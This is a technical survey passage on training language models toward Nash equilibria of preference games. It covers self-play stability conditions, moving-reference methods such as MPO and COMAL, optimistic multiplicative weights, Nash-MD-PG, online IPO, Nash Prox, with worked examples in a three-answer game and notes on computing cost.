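With estimated gradients, the theorem for self-play requires growing batches. Once t is large enough that the initial constants stop mattering, the step size after t steps is about 4/(mt) and the batch size about t/m, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of steps. For three answers with λ = 12, the constants make the first batch about 111,000 comparisons.

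Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to the moving opponent. When the objective is fixed, gradient noise contributes an error proportional to γ², while progress per step is proportional to γ, so smaller steps reduce the noise's effect even with a constant batch size. In self-play, gradient noise also changes the next opponent, and with it the best reply that defines exploitability. Their bound on this effect is proportional to γ. Smaller steps then reduce progress and the noise's effect by the same factor, so the error floor does not change unless larger batches reduce the noise itself.

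A different argument from the same assumptions avoids the growing batches, which the paper describes as "not merely a technical artifact". The penalized exploitability is a smooth function of the parameters, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L + G²/(4λ). Zero-mean noise therefore raises the expected penalized exploitability only by a term proportional to γ². The stability condition ensures that the average step still lowers exploitability, so shrinking the steps is enough, on average, with a constant batch size. The existing proof needs growing batches because it bounds the opponent's shift separately for each noisy step before averaging.

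### What the outer loop adds

A developer who wants a weak penalty can't satisfy the stability condition directly. In the three-answer game, the condition requires a penalty 120 times larger than τ = 0.1. The proximal-point method instead solves a series of inner games with penalty λ = τ + ρ, where ρ is chosen large enough for λ to meet the condition. Self-play is then stable in every inner game, and the sequence of solutions still approaches π_τ for the original, weak penalty.

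The drawback is that more outer steps are needed. With λ = 12 and τ = 0.1, a thousandfold reduction takes about 830 exact outer steps, or about 1,650 under the theorem for approximate steps, and each outer step contains a full run of self-play. Exact Nash Mirror Prox needs 38 steps in the same game, but each requires solving two best-reply problems, which gradient methods can only approximate.

Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the outer bound alone favors the smallest possible ρ, since ρ = 0 would reach π_τ in a single step. But the inner game is then harder to solve, and self-play may be unstable on it. The best ρ is the smallest one at which the inner solver works reliably, and the theorem gives a cautious upper estimate of it.

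### From tables to neural networks

The theorems for EGPO and exact Nash Mirror Prox assume that the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every response. Zhou and colleagues list extending their work to other kinds of policy as future work. In a neural network, changing the parameters to raise one response's probability also changes the probabilities of many others, so the exact update may not correspond to any setting of the parameters.

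The 2026 revision does prove a result for parameterized policies, including neural networks that meet its assumptions. The main assumption concerns the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy responds to a small parameter change in each direction. Its smallest eigenvalue m_F must be positive, so that every direction changes the policy by some minimum amount. If M is the largest possible length of the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), the stability condition becomes

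λ ≥ √2 M²/m_F.

For large networks this penalty is very large. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix sum to the average squared length of the gradient, which is at most M². A network with d parameters has d eigenvalues, each at least m_F, so M²/m_F is at least d. The condition therefore requires λ ≥ √2 d, which is more than 11 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. At τ = 0.1, the theorem for approximate outer steps would then guarantee a thousandfold reduction only after more than a trillion steps.

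Many networks don't meet the assumption. In a language model with separate input and output weights, adding the same vector to the output weights of every token shifts all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged. The Fisher matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, and no penalty satisfies the condition unless the developer removes such redundant directions.

A further assumption is that the network can represent the adjusted payoffs. Small parameter changes can move the policy only in certain directions, and the payoff differences between responses must be close to one of those directions. Any mismatch adds an error that more training does not remove.

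The two settings also need different amounts of data. The estimated gradient contains the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/r(y|x), which can be very large for replies that are rare under the inner reference policy, so the algorithm clips extreme values. For tables, the number of samples needed for a penalized exploitability of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². For neural networks, under the weaker of the paper's two conditions on rare replies, the clipping threshold has to rise as ε falls, and the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁴.

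In their language-model experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues replace the outer loop with a penalty toward a slowly moving average of past parameters. Neither the theorem for tabular policies nor the one for neural-network policies covers this version.

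## Reaching the minimax winner itself

The penalized equilibrium can lose to some policies, so a developer who wants a win rate of at least one half against every policy has to remove the bias the penalty introduces. The developer can make the penalty very weak, keep it but move the reference policy during training, or drop it and stabilize the updates by other means.

### A very weak penalty

If the reference policy is uniform over n responses, every policy's KL divergence from it is at most log n. The penalty then changes any match's payoff by at most τ log n, so the duality gap of the original game exceeds the penalized gap by at most 2τ log n. Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log n), which limits this excess to ε/2, and run EGPO until the penalized gap is also below ε/2. The newest policy then has a gap of at most ε in the original game.

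A weaker penalty slows training because each step of EGPO removes only a fraction ητ of the error. The number of steps is therefore proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of responses this is about 1/ε, but the theorem's step size η also shrinks as n grows. The faster rate that Tiapkin and colleagues proved for the same update avoids this problem. After K steps, the exploitability in the original game is at most

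τ log n + √(KL(π_τ ‖ π_K)/2),

where the first term is the bias and the second is the remaining distance from the penalized equilibrium. The table gives the number of exact steps that guarantee a given exploitability, starting from the uniform policy.

| Proof | Target exploitability | 3 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.01 | 20,000 | 78 million |
| | 0.001 | 270,000 | 910 million |
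| Rate from Tiapkin and colleagues | 0.01 | 1,100 | 8,200 |
| | 0.001 | 16,000 | 114,000 |

With the faster rate, the number of responses matters mainly through its logarithm. The uniform reference is a bigger obstacle for a language model, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues call uniform sampling impractical for this reason and approximate it in their experiments by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature.

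An ordinary reference policy avoids the gibberish but makes the bias harder to remove. For long replies, the earlier bound on the bias, τ log(1/p), is useful only when τ is extremely small, and such a small τ makes noise much harder to handle and good replies much harder to find.

### Moving the reference

Two papers from October 2024 keep the penalty at a moderate strength and change what it pulls toward. Wang and colleagues call their method magnetic preference optimization (MPO), and Liu and colleagues call theirs COMAL. The idea is the same:

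1. Solve the penalized game with the current reference π_t.
2. Make the solution, π_{t+1}, the new reference.
3. Repeat.

This is the proximal-point method without its fixed penalty, so nothing ties the policy to the original reference. The exact formula for the shortfall of a penalized equilibrium shows why it works. Taking π_t as the reference and any minimax winner π⋆ as the rival gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − [P(π⋆ ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2]/τ.

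A minimax winner never loses on average, so the bracket is at least zero. The distance to π⋆ therefore falls in each round by at least the distance the policy moved. This holds for every τ, so the penalty doesn't have to weaken over time.

The next table follows the three-answer game with 75% win rates at τ = 0.1, solved numerically from the fixed-point equation in each round.

| | A | B | C | KL distance from the uniform winner | Strongest opponent's win rate |
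|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.241 | 57.5% |
| Round 1 | 54% | 18% | 28% | 0.101 | 58.9% |
| Round 2 | 36% | 23% | 42% | 0.032 | 53.3% |
| Round 3 | 29% | 31% | 40% | 0.011 | 52.9% |
| Round 4 | 29% | 36% | 35% | 0.004 | 51.4% |

Exploitability rises in the first round, but the KL distance to the equilibrium falls by about two thirds in each later round. A stronger penalty (larger τ) makes each round easier to solve but reduces the progress it makes toward the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, each round divides the KL distance by 1 + 1/(48τ²), so a thousandfold reduction takes 7 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 336 at τ = 1.

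To complete the proof, Liu and colleagues sum the identity over all rounds. The total distance moved is finite, so the moves shrink to zero and the policy approaches one that solving the game again would leave unchanged. They assume that some minimax winner gives every allowed response a positive probability. No response's probability can then fall to zero, because that would make the distance to that winner infinite. All responses must therefore have the same win rate at the limit, or another round would change the policy. That win rate has to be one half, so the limit is a minimax winner.

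Wang and colleagues built MPO on magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2022. The "magnet" is the reference policy, and the update is ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game with a relabeled step size. In a preference game with τ = 0.1, the 2022 theorem already covers step sizes up to 0.385, the same limit as in the sharpest later result for mirror descent. Liu and colleagues trace the moving reference to Arkadi Nemirovski's work on proximal methods and to game-playing programs. One of these is DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached human expert level at the board game Stratego in 2022.

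### When to move it

In practice, a developer can't solve each round exactly and has to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues update the reference after a fixed number of steps, but their proof covers this only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

Moving the reference too often brings back the spiraling. If the reference moves after every step, the penalty pulls each update toward the policy it starts from, so the pull has no effect and the method becomes plain mirror descent. In the three-answer game at τ = 0.1, the largest step size that COMAL's theorem for mirror descent permits is 0.196. With this step size, a linear approximation near the equilibrium predicts that the policy drifts outward if the reference moves every 12 steps or fewer, and converges if it moves every 13 or more.

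Liu and colleagues prove convergence with approximate solutions if the KL error in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t⁴, but the constants make the permitted error very small. In the three-answer game starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it is about 8 × 10^(−26) in the first round. Exact mirror descent reaches that precision in fewer than 6,000 steps at τ = 0.1, but sampled comparisons can't get near it. The theorem supports the method's design more than any particular training schedule.

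Neither paper proves a convergence rate for the whole process. The linear rate that Wang and colleagues advertise applies within each penalized game. Zhou and colleagues accordingly list MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic, meaning it has no bound on the number of steps. Chen and colleagues say MPO needs about 1/δ² steps to reach a duality gap of δ, but the MPO theorems don't establish this.

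### Optimistic multiplicative weights

A third approach uses no penalty at all. Optimistic multiplicative weights finds its trial policy u_t from the previous measurement:

u_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ u_{t−1})),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ u_t)).

The first line uses the last win rates as a forecast of the next ones. The second goes back to π_t and uses the new measurement. In the three-answer game with η = 1, each step multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by 0.989. The extragradient method has a factor of 0.990 and needs twice as many measurements per step.

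Chen and colleagues prove that this method converges linearly after a burn-in period if some minimax winner gives every response a positive probability and the step size η is below 1/(2L), where L is the largest distance of any win rate from one half. Since L is at most 1/2, any η below 1 is small enough.

Two other constants control the speed:

- q is the smallest probability that the limiting minimax winner gives to any response.
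- C measures how clearly the win rates reveal an error. If the probabilities of a policy differ by a total of d from those of the nearest minimax winner, some response's win rate against it is at least Cd away from one half.

For n responses and a starting KL distance of D, the burn-in is at most proportional to

D³ η² L² n² / [(1 − 4η²L²) C⁴ q⁶],

provided that η isn't extremely small. After that, the KL distance shrinks roughly as exp(−kη²C²q³t) for some constant k.

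Burn-in can be long when a good response starts out rare. Suppose the policy is close to balanced among the responses it commonly gives, but a response with a probability of one in a billion beats it 60% of the time. With η = 1, the rare response's log-odds rise by about 0.1 per step, so it needs about 207 steps to become common. Its probability grows exponentially during that time, but the policy as a whole barely changes and the distance to equilibrium hardly falls. To capture this progress in their proof, Chen and colleagues add to the distance a second quantity that tracks the growth in log-probabilities. Burn-in ends once the distance, plus a small correction, is below q.

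An earlier theorem by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues gave a burn-in bound with the factor exp(4 log n/q). For three responses and q = 0.01, that factor is about 10^191, while 1/q⁶ is 10^12. The new bound is much smaller but still far from practical. Because q is the smallest of n probabilities that sum to one, it is at most 1/n, so n²/q⁶ is at least n⁸, or 10^24 for 1,000 responses.

Actual convergence can be much faster than these bounds guarantee. In the three-answer game, q = 1/3 and C = 3/16, and a start at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is past the burn-in. With η = 1, a thousandfold reduction in KL distance takes about 320 steps near the equilibrium. The theorem's rate would give about 5,300 steps if k were 1. Chen and colleagues believe neither of their bounds is tight.

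Under their assumption, the minimax winner closest to the current policy is the same at every step, so the algorithm converges to the winner closest to its starting policy. If training starts from the reference policy, this is also the winner that the penalized equilibrium approaches as τ goes to zero. The moving-reference method converges to the same winner, because each of its rounds also leaves the closest winner unchanged.

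In simulations with 10 responses, the algorithm's duality gap fell at a linear rate in every game Chen and colleagues tried, while the gap for methods with a penalty of 0.001 leveled off. The algorithm also did better than the other methods in tests with a small neural network and 100 responses. However, they built nearly all of these games around random policies that tie with every response, which guarantees that the theorem's assumption holds. They didn't have the computing resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

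### One bad response

COMAL's theorem and the one for optimistic multiplicative weights both assume a minimax winner that gives every allowed response positive probability. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild. It is weaker than the fixed limit on log-probability ratios throughout training that some earlier proofs assume, but it is very unlikely to hold for a language model.

This is because if some minimax winner gives every response positive probability, then every response ties with every minimax winner. Let π′ be such a winner and π⋆ any minimax winner. The two policies tie, so the average of P(y ≻ π⋆) over responses y from π′ is one half. No response beats π⋆ more than half the time, and π′ gives each response positive probability, so even one win rate below one half would bring the average below one half.

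If the three-answer game also includes a gibberish response J that loses to each of A, B and C 99% of the time, the minimax winner is still uniform over A, B and C. J beats it only 1% of the time, so the assumption fails. It would also fail if J were a sensible answer that won 49% of the time. COMAL allows only responses that the fine-tuned model can produce, but a language model normally gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so this restriction excludes almost nothing.

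Even among good responses, the assumption rarely holds by chance. Suppose each pair's win rate is random, independent of the others and equally likely to lie above or below one half by any given amount. For even n, there is almost never a policy that ties with every response. For odd n, there is almost always exactly one set of weights that produces such ties, up to scaling, but the weights form a policy only if they all have the same sign. By symmetry, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2^(1−n), which is 25% for three responses and about 0.1% for eleven.

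The algorithm can still work when the assumption fails. An older theorem by Wei and colleagues covers optimistic multiplicative weights whenever the minimax winner is unique, even if that winner gives some responses zero probability. The theorem usually applies, though with much worse constants, because a game with random win rates has a unique minimax winner with probability one. This counts against the argument by Chen and colleagues that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria, which would make the theorem of little use.

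For the moving reference, the assumption is unnecessary if there are finitely many responses and each round is solved exactly. A result Albert Tucker proved in 1956 guarantees a minimax winner π⋆ that beats every response it doesn't use by at least some margin g > 0. In each round, π⋆ therefore beats the new policy by at least g times the probability that policy puts on those responses. Summing the earlier identity over all rounds shows that these probabilities add up to at most τ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_1)/g, so they go to zero. In the example, each round at τ = 0.1 divides the odds of J by about 134.

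The probabilities of the responses that π⋆ uses can't shrink to zero, so the policy approaches points where those responses all tie. Any two such limit points would be equally far from every minimax winner near π⋆, which is possible only if they are the same point, so the policies converge. A rival that beat the limit would gain a fixed amount in every late round, but the version of the identity for arbitrary rivals keeps its total gain finite. No such rival can therefore exist, and the limit is a minimax winner.

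This argument also repairs a gap in the proof by Wang and colleagues, who don't assume that a minimax winner uses every response. Their proof relies on each round making some minimum amount of progress until the policy reaches equilibrium. Suppose that A ties with B, A beats C, and C beats B by the same margin. A policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 90% and C never is not a minimax winner, since C beats it. But with this policy as the reference, the next solution is identical, because C's probability stays at zero. Policies close to this one make almost no progress in a round, so there is no positive minimum.

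### Arbitrarily slow convergence

An algorithm with guaranteed linear convergence can still take a very long time to get close to equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that for any small δ > 0 there is a game with two actions per player in which the duality gap of optimistic multiplicative weights after 1/δ rounds is still above a constant that doesn't depend on δ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this result, which is consistent with their theorem because the hard games have a very small q.

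These games give the two players different roles, so they aren't preference games. A symmetric game with two responses is trivial, since one response wins or they tie, but a preference game with four responses can reproduce the original games. Each response specifies an action for each role, and its chance of beating another response depends on its average result over the two roles. If training starts from a uniform policy, the choices for the two roles stay independent, and each follows the original two-action dynamics with half the step size. The minimax winner uses all four responses, so the game satisfies the full-support assumption, but training can still take arbitrarily long.

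The algorithm adds up every past win rate with equal weight, so a response that did well for a long time builds a large lead that takes a long time to undo after it starts losing. A fixed penalty reduces the influence of old win rates by shrinking the old log-odds by a fraction ητ at each step. This is why EGPO with a small τ has a bound of about 1/ε for every game with a given number of responses. The moving reference doesn't share this advantage because it also adds up win rates without discounting old ones.

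The average of all the trial policies avoids this problem. With a uniform start and a step size just below 1, its exploitability after T steps is at most about (log n)/T in any game. For 1,000 responses, about 700 steps guarantee an exploitability of 0.01, compared with 8,200 for the newest policy under a weak penalty.

In 2025, Cai, Luo and colleagues showed how to turn this into a guarantee for the newest policy, in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Each player runs a learning algorithm in private but actually plays the average of everything the algorithm has chosen so far. The players observe payoffs only against the opponent's average, but they can recover what the algorithm needs. If π̄_t is the average of the first t policies, then

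P(y ≻ π_t) = t P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

The algorithm therefore behaves exactly as if the players had used its choices directly, but the latest policy they play is the average of those choices. This gives a 1/T rate without any assumption about the equilibrium.

The reduction is less useful for a language model. The newest policy is still a mixture of all past models, so the developer must store them all or train a new network to imitate the mixture. The subtraction also magnifies noise. At step 1,000, an error of 0.001 in each measured win rate can become an error of 2 in the recovered win rate. A developer who controls both players can avoid this by measuring win rates against π_t directly, but then the method is ordinary averaging.

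### Whether to remove the bias

Whether reaching the minimax winner is desirable depends on how accurate the preference model is on responses far from the reference.

In the earlier example where the preference model wrongly favors a rare gibberish reply J, a fixed reference with τ = 0.1 keeps J to about one reply in 18,000. A moving reference multiplies J's odds by about 55 each round, so the policy gives J 14% of the time after three rounds and 90% after four. Optimistic multiplicative weights with η = 1 takes about 35 steps to make J as common as the sensible answer. Both methods are working correctly, since "always J" is the minimax winner under this preference model.

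Running more rounds has much the same effect as weakening the penalty. In any game with two answers, k rounds at penalty strength τ give exactly the same policy as one round at τ/k, so four rounds at τ = 0.1 match one round at τ = 0.025. With more answers the match is only approximate, but stopping after a few rounds still limits how far the policy can move from where it started.

Removing the bias completely makes sense when the comparisons are reliable for any response the policy might produce. Zhou and colleagues assume this by treating the preferences as ground truth that annotators can supply on request. The assumption is realistic when the policy chooses from a short list of responses that people have compared directly, or when a program can check which of two answers is correct.

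With a learned preference model and free text, moving the reference a few times is safer than running any of these methods to convergence. As with lowering τ, the developer should move the reference only if the human win rate matches the model's prediction, because the next round would amplify any errors.

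## Running the solver on a language model

On a language model, the solver uses sampled comparisons instead of exact win rates. The policy π_θ generates a few responses, the preference model compares them, and a gradient step updates the network's parameters θ to make winning responses more likely.

### One iteration

Munos and colleagues call their version of Nash-MD for neural networks Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. Each iteration has four steps:

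1. Pick a random prompt x.
2. Sample a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the opponent.
3. Query the preference model for P(y ≻ y′ | x).
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction

∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) × [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step, and is positive if y won by more than the penalty for overusing it. The average step over samples follows the exact gradient of the penalized payoff P_τ(π_θ ≻ π′) for a fixed opponent π′.

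Subtracting the baseline of 1/2 doesn't change this average, because ∇_θ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, but it does reduce the noise. Without it, the bracket would be positive for most losing responses too, and they would differ from winning responses only in the size of their steps. Any policy scores 1/2 against itself, so the baseline is already known, whereas many reinforcement learning methods train a second network to estimate it.

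This worked update uses the three-answer game with the policy and the reference both at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a separate parameter for each answer, τ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1. The policy samples C and the opponent samples A. The preference model returns 0.75, and the penalty is zero because the policy still equals the reference, so the bracket is 0.25. The gradient of log π(C) is −0.6 for A's parameter, −0.3 for B's and 0.9 for C's. The parameters change by −0.15, −0.075 and 0.225, which gives a new policy of (0.561, 0.303, 0.136). If the next pair is C against A again, the penalty is 0.1 × log(0.136/0.1), or 0.031, and the bracket falls to 0.219. If it is C against B instead, the bracket is −0.281 and the update makes C less likely.

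A single sample gives little information about the overall direction. The next table compares the average change over all samples, when the opponent is the current policy, with the mirror-descent step for η = 1.

| Change in log-odds parameter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, on average | 0.030 | −0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mirror descent, up to a constant | 0.050 | −0.125 | 0.075 |

C has the highest win rate, but the policy gradient raises A's parameter four times as much as C's, because the policy samples A six times as often. The theorems for mirror descent therefore don't apply directly to this loop.

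For a real response, log π_θ(y|x) and the penalty are both sums over tokens. Munos and colleagues note that the gradient for each token needs only the penalty terms from that token onward, since a token can't affect the ones before it. If annotators are available during training, they can replace the preference model, and the bracket then uses 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This removes the preference model's errors but adds noise. For C against A, the bracket would be 0.5 three quarters of the time and −0.5 otherwise.

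### Choosing the opponent

Munos and colleagues test four kinds of opponent, three of which use the current policy, the fixed reference policy, or both. Self-play uses the current policy, best-response training uses the reference policy, and Nash-MD-PG uses a geometric mixture of the two, proportional to π_θ^(1−α) π_ref^α, where α is the mixing weight. In the exact algorithm, α equals ητ and shrinks over time, but for language models they tune α separately and keep it constant.

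A constant α above zero moves the stopping point away from the regularized equilibrium π_τ, as a constant step size does in exact Nash-MD. The table shows the stopping points in the three-answer game with τ = 0.1 and the reference at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Opponent | A | B | C | Win rate of "always C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (α = 0) | 53.8% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixture (α = 0.125) | 54.5% | 16.0% | 29.5% | 59.6% |
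| Reference (α = 1) | 76.9% | 6.7% | 16.5% | 67.5% |

A small α does little harm here and can damp the oscillations of self-play. Training only against the reference produces a policy that specializes in beating the reference and that other policies can easily beat. Munos and colleagues suspect this happened in their summarization experiments, where they got their best results with α between 0.125 and 0.375.

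The fourth opponent, used in the Nash-EMA-PG variant, is an exponential moving average of past parameters. Each update sets the average to, for example, 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the new parameters, so it reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates. If training converges, the average converges to the policy, and the limit is again π_τ. The formula in the paper instead mixes the current parameters with the initial ones. This is probably a misprint, because with a weight of 0.999 on the initial parameters, the opponent would hardly differ from the initial model.

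### Mixing two models token by token

Munos and colleagues mix the two models at each token. They compute both models' logits for the next token, average them with weights 1 − α and α, and sample from the resulting distribution. Sampling from a geometric mixture of the two whole-response distributions is impractical because its normalizing constant sums over every possible response. Choosing one model at random to write the whole response would sample from an ordinary average of the probabilities instead of a geometric one.

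This gives a different distribution. Suppose both models begin a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and "Yes" ends the response. After "No", the policy adds an apology 90% of the time and the reference does so 10% of the time. With α = 1/2, the exact mixture gives "Yes" 62.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the models disagree. The token-by-token version gives "Yes" 50% of the time, because the models agree on the first token and their later disagreement doesn't affect it.

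The discrepancy can build up over a long response. Each token has its own normalizing constant, which is 1 where the models assign the same next-token probabilities and smaller where they don't. If the constant is 0.99 at each of 200 tokens, the exact mixture gives that response about an eighth of the weight, relative to a response on which the models' probabilities match at every token. Munos and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work.

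The mixing code is also easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the Nash-MD trainer in version 0.13.0 of TRL, an open-source training library, sampled from the wrong policy when the model used adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen network). A quick test is to set α to 0, where the opponent's token probabilities should match the current policy's, and then to 1, where they should match the reference's.

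### A squared-error loss

Another route starts from the fixed-point equation for π_τ. Taking its logarithm for two responses and subtracting removes the normalizing constant:

log[π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π_τ(y′)/π_ref(y′)] = [P(y ≻ π_τ) − P(y′ ≻ π_τ)]/τ.

Δ denotes the left side with the current policy in place of π_τ. Training can then minimize the squared difference between Δ and the right side, with the current policy as the opponent. The win rates on the right side are unknown, but their difference can be estimated by comparing y and y′ with a third response y″ from the current policy and subtracting the results. Zhou and colleagues prove that using these noisy estimates leaves the average gradient unchanged.

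If y and y′ also come from the current policy, the third response is unnecessary. The loss becomes

(Δ − (p − 1/2)/τ)²,

where p is 1 if y beats y′ and 0 if it loses, or the preference model's probability. This is the online version of identity preference optimization, or online IPO. As with INPO's loss, the comparisons average out to win rates against the policy. At τ = 0.1, a win sets a target of 5 for Δ and a loss sets a target of −5. C beats A 75% of the time, so their average target is 2.5. The actual value of Δ for this pair at the equilibrium in the table above is only 1.14, because comparisons with B pull C down and A up.

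Online IPO turns out to be self-play policy gradient in another form. The gradient of the loss for one pair, treating the sampled responses as fixed, is

−(2/τ) × [p − 1/2 − τΔ] × [∇_θ log π_θ(y) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y′)].

Gradient descent on this loss raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, unless the penalty outweighs the result of the comparison. When both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the loss is −4/τ times the gradient of the penalized payoff in self-play. Tiapkin and colleagues credit this equivalence to Daniele Calandriello and colleagues (2024) and add that it holds for each sampled pair, not just on average, if the policy-gradient method also trains on both responses and uses each as the other's baseline. Their stability condition for self-play therefore also applies to online IPO.

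Because of the factor of 4/τ, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the steps on the payoff ten times larger under plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate. One formula in the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues gives the target as p/(2τ), which is correct only if a loss counts as −1. A later formula gives the correct target when a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1.

### One gradient step or a full inner solution

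Each update in the convergence theorems is the exact solution to an optimization problem. To implement this faithfully with a neural network, developers would freeze the current policy, train a new one on the update's objective until it stops improving, and then repeat from the new policy. Each update would need its own training run, which developers usually stop after a few gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues object that most theorems don't account for the resulting errors, which can accumulate.

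Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step before it updates the opponent. The exact update penalizes KL divergence from the mixture of the current policy and the reference, while Nash-MD-PG penalizes divergence from the reference alone. On the first gradient step, the gradients of the two penalties point in the same direction, because the current policy's divergence from itself is at its minimum and contributes no gradient. The directions would differ on later steps if the mixture stayed frozen.

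Taking too many inner steps can move the policy away from equilibrium. If a developer froze the sampled responses and minimized the online IPO loss completely, the new policy would be the best reply to the old one. In the three-answer game with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, repeating this would multiply a small distance from equilibrium by 1.44 each time. Small single steps on fresh samples converge in the same game. INPO avoids the problem by adding a term to its loss that keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so its inner solution is a moderate mirror-descent step.

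Large batches are a practical reason for nesting, since generating text is slow and a developer may want to train on each response more than once. The responses then come from an older policy. Tang and colleagues avoid this by making one optimizer update per batch. They draw five responses per prompt and use them to estimate each response's win rate against the current policy π_t. Their starting point is SPPO, a self-play method without a penalty toward the reference, whose loss is

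(log[π_θ(y)/π_t(y)] − η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])².

The 1/2 approximates the normalizing constant of the mirror-descent update well when η is small. Tang and colleagues add the penalty toward the reference as a separate term. They prefer this loss to pairwise ones, which constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. A pairwise loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response's probability falls faster.

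### Uniform sampling in EGPO

Zhou and colleagues make a single gradient step equal the exact update, at least when the policy is a table of probabilities. They sample y and y′ uniformly from all n responses and draw only the third response, y″, from the opponent. Every response's parameter then moves at the same rate, however rarely the policy produces that response. With a learning rate of ητn/4, one step on the squared-error loss is exactly a mirror-descent step, like the one in the second row of the first table in this section. Both of EGPO's steps can be taken this way, each from the same starting parameters.

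For text, Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by drawing from the current policy, but they allow only the ten most likely tokens at each position and set the temperature to 2, which halves the logits. A token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely. This makes the responses more varied, but the sampling is still not uniform. If one response is normally e^40 times as likely as another, it is still roughly e^20, or 500 million, times as likely at the higher temperature.

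The equivalence doesn't hold for neural networks either. Tiapkin and colleagues found that EGPO's trial step wasn't enough to stabilize training in a synthetic game with a neural policy.

### A slowly moving target

Nash Prox, the method Tiapkin and colleagues recommend for language models, adds the proximal-point penalty to online IPO. It keeps a target policy π_target as well as the reference. With penalty strengths τ toward the reference and ρ toward the target, and λ = τ + ρ, define

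ℓ(y) = (τ/λ) log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] + (ρ/λ) log[π_θ(y)/π_target(y)].

The loss is

(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (p − 1/2)/λ)².

Tiapkin and colleagues set ρ = 10τ in their synthetic game. At τ = 0.1, the target after a win is then 0.45 instead of 5, so a single noisy comparison has much less influence.

Nash Prox uses the same formula as INPO, with a step size of 1/λ and the target in place of the previous policy. INPO draws responses from the frozen previous policy, so minimizing its loss gives a mirror-descent step. Nash Prox instead draws them from the current policy, so its opponent changes as it trains, and with a frozen target it would stop at the equilibrium of the inner game.

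After each gradient step, the target's parameters move a fraction κ of the way toward the current ones, so one proximal-point step takes about 1/κ gradient steps. Tiapkin and colleagues got better results by slowing the target down over time, with κ = 1/(0.3t + 1) in the synthetic game. At step 1,000, the target moves 1/301 of the way.

The same kind of loss also works outside text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The paper approximates the log-ratios by comparing how well the models predict the noise at a randomly chosen step. It also replaces the squared error with a logistic loss. This loss has no finite target when one image is always preferred, so the pulls toward the previous policy and the reference no longer set a definite stopping point for that pair.

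### Computing cost

The table compares the minimum work per prompt for one update. Querying the preference model in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

| Method | Responses | Comparisons | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 2 | 1 | none |
| Nash Prox | 2 | 1 | response probabilities under the target policy |
| Nash-MD-PG | 2 | 1 | two models run for each token of the opponent's response |
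| EGPO | 6 | 4 | a trial update and a return to the saved parameters |

The compute needed depends heavily on the software. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with adapters and estimated that the existing code for Nash-MD and EGPO would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, so they left both out of their language-model comparison. The bottleneck in Nash-MD was sampling from the geometric mixture, and in EGPO it was repeatedly moving the optimizer's stored data out of memory and back. Better code could reduce both, so the estimate reflects the current implementations more than the algorithms.

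Tuning multiplies the compute required. Munos and colleagues tried nine mixing weights. If each run took 1,000 GPU-hours, that would total 9,000 GPU-hours, not counting any search over τ.

### Choosing among samples without retraining

A developer who can't change the model's parameters can still solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples N responses from the base model, compares every pair, and uses linear programming to find the minimax winner, which is a probability distribution over those responses. The user receives one response drawn from that distribution.

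Their faster alternative runs a form of optimistic mirror descent on the N responses and returns the average policy. Averaging is easy here because each policy is a list of N probabilities. With 64 samples, linear programming raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, and mirror descent raised it to 73.1%. The test used 100 prompts, too few to show which method is better.

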